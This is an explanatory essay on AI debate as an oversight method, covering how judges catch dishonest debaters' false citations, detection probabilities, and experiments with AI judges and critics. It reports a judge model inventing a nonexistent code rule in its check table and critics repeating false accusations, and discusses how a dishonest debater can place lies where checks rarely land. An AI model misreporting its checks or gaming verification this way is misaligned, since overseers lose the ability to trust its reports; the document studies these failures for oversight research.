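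Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of a debate the judge has to read. In the method they call cross-examination, one debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other names a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step it is, the claimed result and the two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, this takes at most

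log₂ *s* + 3

bits. That comes to about 23 bits for a million steps, and doubling the length of the computation adds only one more. A flagged citation works in much the same way, since the judge reads the accusation and opens one source.

On the web, though, the opponent may not find the error, whereas the debaters in the 2026 proof always do because they have unlimited computing power. The proof also defines in advance what counts as a valid step, while people can disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. A cherry-picked case may have no false step to point to.

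Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it has a flaw that the opponent can't efficiently find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have a partial answer, which they explain with an example about published papers. Alice says that most papers on a question support her claim, and puts the share at two thirds. If most of them really don't, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, doesn't know which ones. He picks one at random from the two thirds and catches a lie with probability

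(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Ten picks would catch Alice about 94% of the time. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single lie could create her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, he can instead object that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts can work with substantially fewer checks than theirs.

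The same reasoning applies to the ten mask studies. Eight of them contradict the dishonest debater's position, so a debater who claims a majority by naming six is wrong about at least four. One random check catches a lie with probability 4/6 × 0.9 = 0.60, even if the opponent doesn't know which studies to check. If the studies had split six to four against the debater, only two of the six claims would be false, and the probability would be 0.30, which is too low to deter lying. Bob's objection would help in that case, but it would also defeat a debater who truthfully said that six of the ten studies agreed.

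Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose methods that don't use an opposing debater. They doubt that two AI models will always be equally able, or that one of them will be truthful. In one method, a single AI commits to its answers before the judge chooses which to check, so it can't adjust them afterward. This works if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the answers wrong. If it would hold with 10% wrong, for instance, a dishonest AI has to falsify more than 10% to change the conclusion, and 30 random checks would find at least one false answer about 96% of the time. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge may have to check them all.

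### One check and no opponent

A judge may have time for only one check and no opponent to point out what to check. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a speaker who knows two facts and wants a listener to grant a request, when the listener can verify only one of the facts. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a candidate who did well in two earlier jobs, but the employer has time to interview only one of the previous employers.

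Suppose each of the two facts is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the request is justified if the numbers add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and checks one number will be wrong at least 1/4 of the time. The listener does no better by asking the speaker for both numbers, checking one at random and accepting the request if that number is accurate, because a speaker with an unjustified request can lie about only one number and succeed half the time.

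Under the best rule, the speaker has to point to one number that is at least 2/3. The listener checks only that number, and the mistake rate falls to 1/6. The high threshold makes up for letting the speaker choose what the listener sees.

A high bar doesn't suit every question. If a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, knowing what only one of them said is of little use. Here the best rule is to ask what both said and check one at random. With two facts and one check, the best rule has a mistake rate of at most 1/3. If few requests are justified, the listener can refuse them all. Otherwise, a random check stops at least half of the unjustified ones.

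Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested a similar game in a laboratory. The two numbers ran from 1 to 9, and the request was justified if they added up to at least 11. In one version the listener chose which number to check, and in the other the speaker chose which to reveal. Speakers usually exaggerated their weaker number and, when they had the choice, revealed the stronger one. Listeners' earnings did not differ significantly between the versions, but in both, listeners earned less than they would have by following the best rule, which accepts any speaker with a number of at least 7 and gives the wrong answer for 15 of the 81 possible pairs.

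A debater asked to choose one citation for checking would presumably pick its best. A judge can still learn something from that citation, but only by asking whether it is strong enough to support most of the case. Its accuracy is almost no evidence that the debater's other citations are accurate.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker, but a debate judge may well have a reason, because checking takes time. If checks deter every false citation, the judge finds no problems and is tempted to stop checking, and then debaters can gain by lying again. A debate platform should therefore set the number of checks in advance.

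### When a few checks made judges worse

In a small 2026 experiment, AI judges allowed a limited number of checks made more mistakes than judges allowed none. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, then produced 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy.

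Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model well behind today's best, debated each question for three rounds. Both could read the description of the world. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a particular statement. This checker could answer yes, no or not addressed. One judge was the same model as the debaters, and the other was a much smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

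| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

To find out why, the experimenter read debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when it asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the checker answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but not whether there was a dispute. The checker should have answered "not addressed", and its "no" made the honest debater appear to be lying.

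About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a yes, and concluded that the debater's whole case was better.

The deterrence condition leaves this second effect out. When a random check lands on one of a dishonest debater's seven sound citations, it may make the false one more believable. Suppose a check that finds nothing wrong raises the debater's chance of winning from 45% to 50%. With one random check, a debater with one false citation among eight then wins with probability

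0.1125 × 0.05 + 0.8875 × 0.50 ≈ 0.449

This is almost exactly what it would have won with no check at all.

The figures for up to five checks come from 318 debates, three on each of 106 questions. One confusing question can produce three mistakes, so the results are less certain than if each debate had used a different question. The larger judge's rise from 6 mistakes to 30 is still hard to attribute to chance, but the smaller judge's changes are less clear. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. A judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time would make no mistakes in about half of samples that size, so the lack of mistakes doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

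The larger judge also had little room to improve, because it was right 98% of the time without any checks. The experiment didn't test deterrence either. The judges read the same debates however many checks they had, so the debaters couldn't respond by lying less. Even so, a judge who can make only a few checks needs a reliable checker and some help choosing what to ask.

### When an accusation replaces checking

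An opponent can provide that help, but a judge may accept the opponent's accusation without checking it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, the judge saw only the proposer's defense.

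The table shows how often the critic objected to wrong and right answers, which can be calculated from the reported totals. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own, such as tracing the code on a new input. The last column gives the effect of debate on the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate | Gain from debate |
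|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 1% | 88% | 91% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 49% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 5% | 99% | 98% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 4% | 82% | 31% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 63% | 16% | 67% | 53% | −0.2 points |

Debate helped the three judges that kept checking. The other two, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, checked less once a critic had spoken, and debate made no significant difference to their scores. Their checking fell even more in a comparison where they saw the proposer's answer either alone or with the critic's first message. Adding that message cut checking from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B.

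In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. These problems occurred together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The checking rates come from Claude Opus, which reviewed the transcripts, and no human checked its reviews. For the programming problems, it reviewed only about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a success and a failure from these experiments. In the success, a program had to construct a tree, a branching network of points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The judge first accepted the program after tracing it through the examples that came with the problem. The critic then pointed out that the program allowed totals that were too small. The judge worked out that three points need a total of at least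 five, tried a total of three and found the bug.

In the failure, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero, though it had no such rule, and rejected the objection with 99% confidence. A judge might likewise claim to have opened a source when it hasn't.

These results suggest that 80% was an optimistic guess for how often an opponent flags a false citation. The critics objected to between 47% and 78% of wrong answers. If the gpt-oss critic's rate carried over to citations, and its judge followed up only 31% of the time, the probability of detection would be

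0.47 × 0.31 × 0.9 ≈ 0.13

For the Gemini pairing, the same calculation gives about 0.64, well above the threshold of 0.375. Finding errors in code differs from finding errors in citations, so these figures are rough guides at best. The critics could also agree with the proposer, so they had less reason to make false accusations than a dishonest debater would.

Critics still made some false claims. One said that a row of numbers contained an illegal 7, and repeated this after the proposer had quoted the row, which had a 6 in that place. Removing the later replies barely changed the judges' verdicts in the pairings where debate helped. But in a debate about citations, the accused side should probably get to reply, because it can point the judge to the sentence that disproves the accusation.

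Telling judges to check harder does not reliably help. The original instructions asked judges to construct their own tests, and one judge rejected the debaters' shared view that a program was correct, describing a bug that a line in the program already prevented. Simpler instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's score in consultancy by about eight points and hardly changed its score in debate. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in debate by 5.5 points, partly because the model more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format.

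### Choosing who checks

The judge, a tool and the opponent can share the work. Suppose each side cites eight sources, and only one citation, by the dishonest debater, is false. Every check catches 90% of false citations and wrongly condemns 10% of sound ones. The opponent flags the false citation 80% of the time, and the dishonest debater always accuses one sound citation in return. If all errors are independent, the methods compare as follows:

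| Method | Checks by the judge | False citation caught | Honest debater wrongly punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge checks four citations from each side at random | 8 | 45% | 34% |
| Tool checks everything, with no follow-up | 0 | 90% | 57% |
| Tool checks everything, and judge rechecks what it flags | About 2.4 on average | 81% | 8% |
| Each side flags one citation, and judge checks it | At most 2 | 72% | 10% |

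All four methods catch the false citation often enough to pass the threshold, but the first two would also punish the honest debater far too often. Random checking by the judge is the worst use of time, because most checks go to citations that nobody has reason to doubt.

A tool can check every citation with little effort, but it is less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim than at confirming that the source exists. An opponent who has read the source is better able to notice a missing qualification or a misleading comparison. The opponent can also point out which false citation matters most, which a tool that treats them all alike can't do.

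An opponent adds less when the judge could have found the error alone. In the experiment with critics, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the larger model that was already debating replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge. The larger judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate.

The tool and the opponent can also each catch false citations that the other misses. In the example, the opponent misses the false citation 20% of the time. If the judge then rechecks what the tool flags, the judge catches 81% of those cases, and the total caught rises from 72% to about 88%.
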